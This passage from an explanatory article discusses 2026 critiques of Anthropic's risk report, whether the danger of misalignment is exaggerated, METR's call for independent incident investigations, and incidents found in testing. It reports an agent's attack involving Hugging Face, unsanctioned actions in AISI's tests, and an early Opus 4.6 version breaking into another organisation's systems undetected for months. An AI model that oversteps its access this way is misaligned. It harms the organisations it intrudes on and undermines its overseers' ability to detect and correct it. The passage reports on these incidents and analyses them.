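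Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had a narrower basis for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relying solely on the company's internal version of the report. They call their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), complains that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic had not used its power to request an external review. He also objects that the August report covers the situation only up to July 15, ten days before the unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests began.

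Other critics think the danger is exaggerated. The essay in Breakthrough Journal finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards, and points out that every high-profile incident came from training or testing. But *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the attack's investigators, calls it a major warning shot. Both can be right, because an incident in testing can be a precursor of a worse event without showing how often that event will happen.

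METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents, like those that follow an accident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the investigators would ask which safeguards were active, whether training had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. The answers could improve estimates of how often an agent takes an opportunity, but the cause may be hard to find. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and did not find a single root cause.

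Some incidents in ordinary use may have gone unnoticed. METR said in March that it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In January, an early version of that model had broken into another organisation's systems during one of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic did not find out until August, after its first search had missed the transcript.
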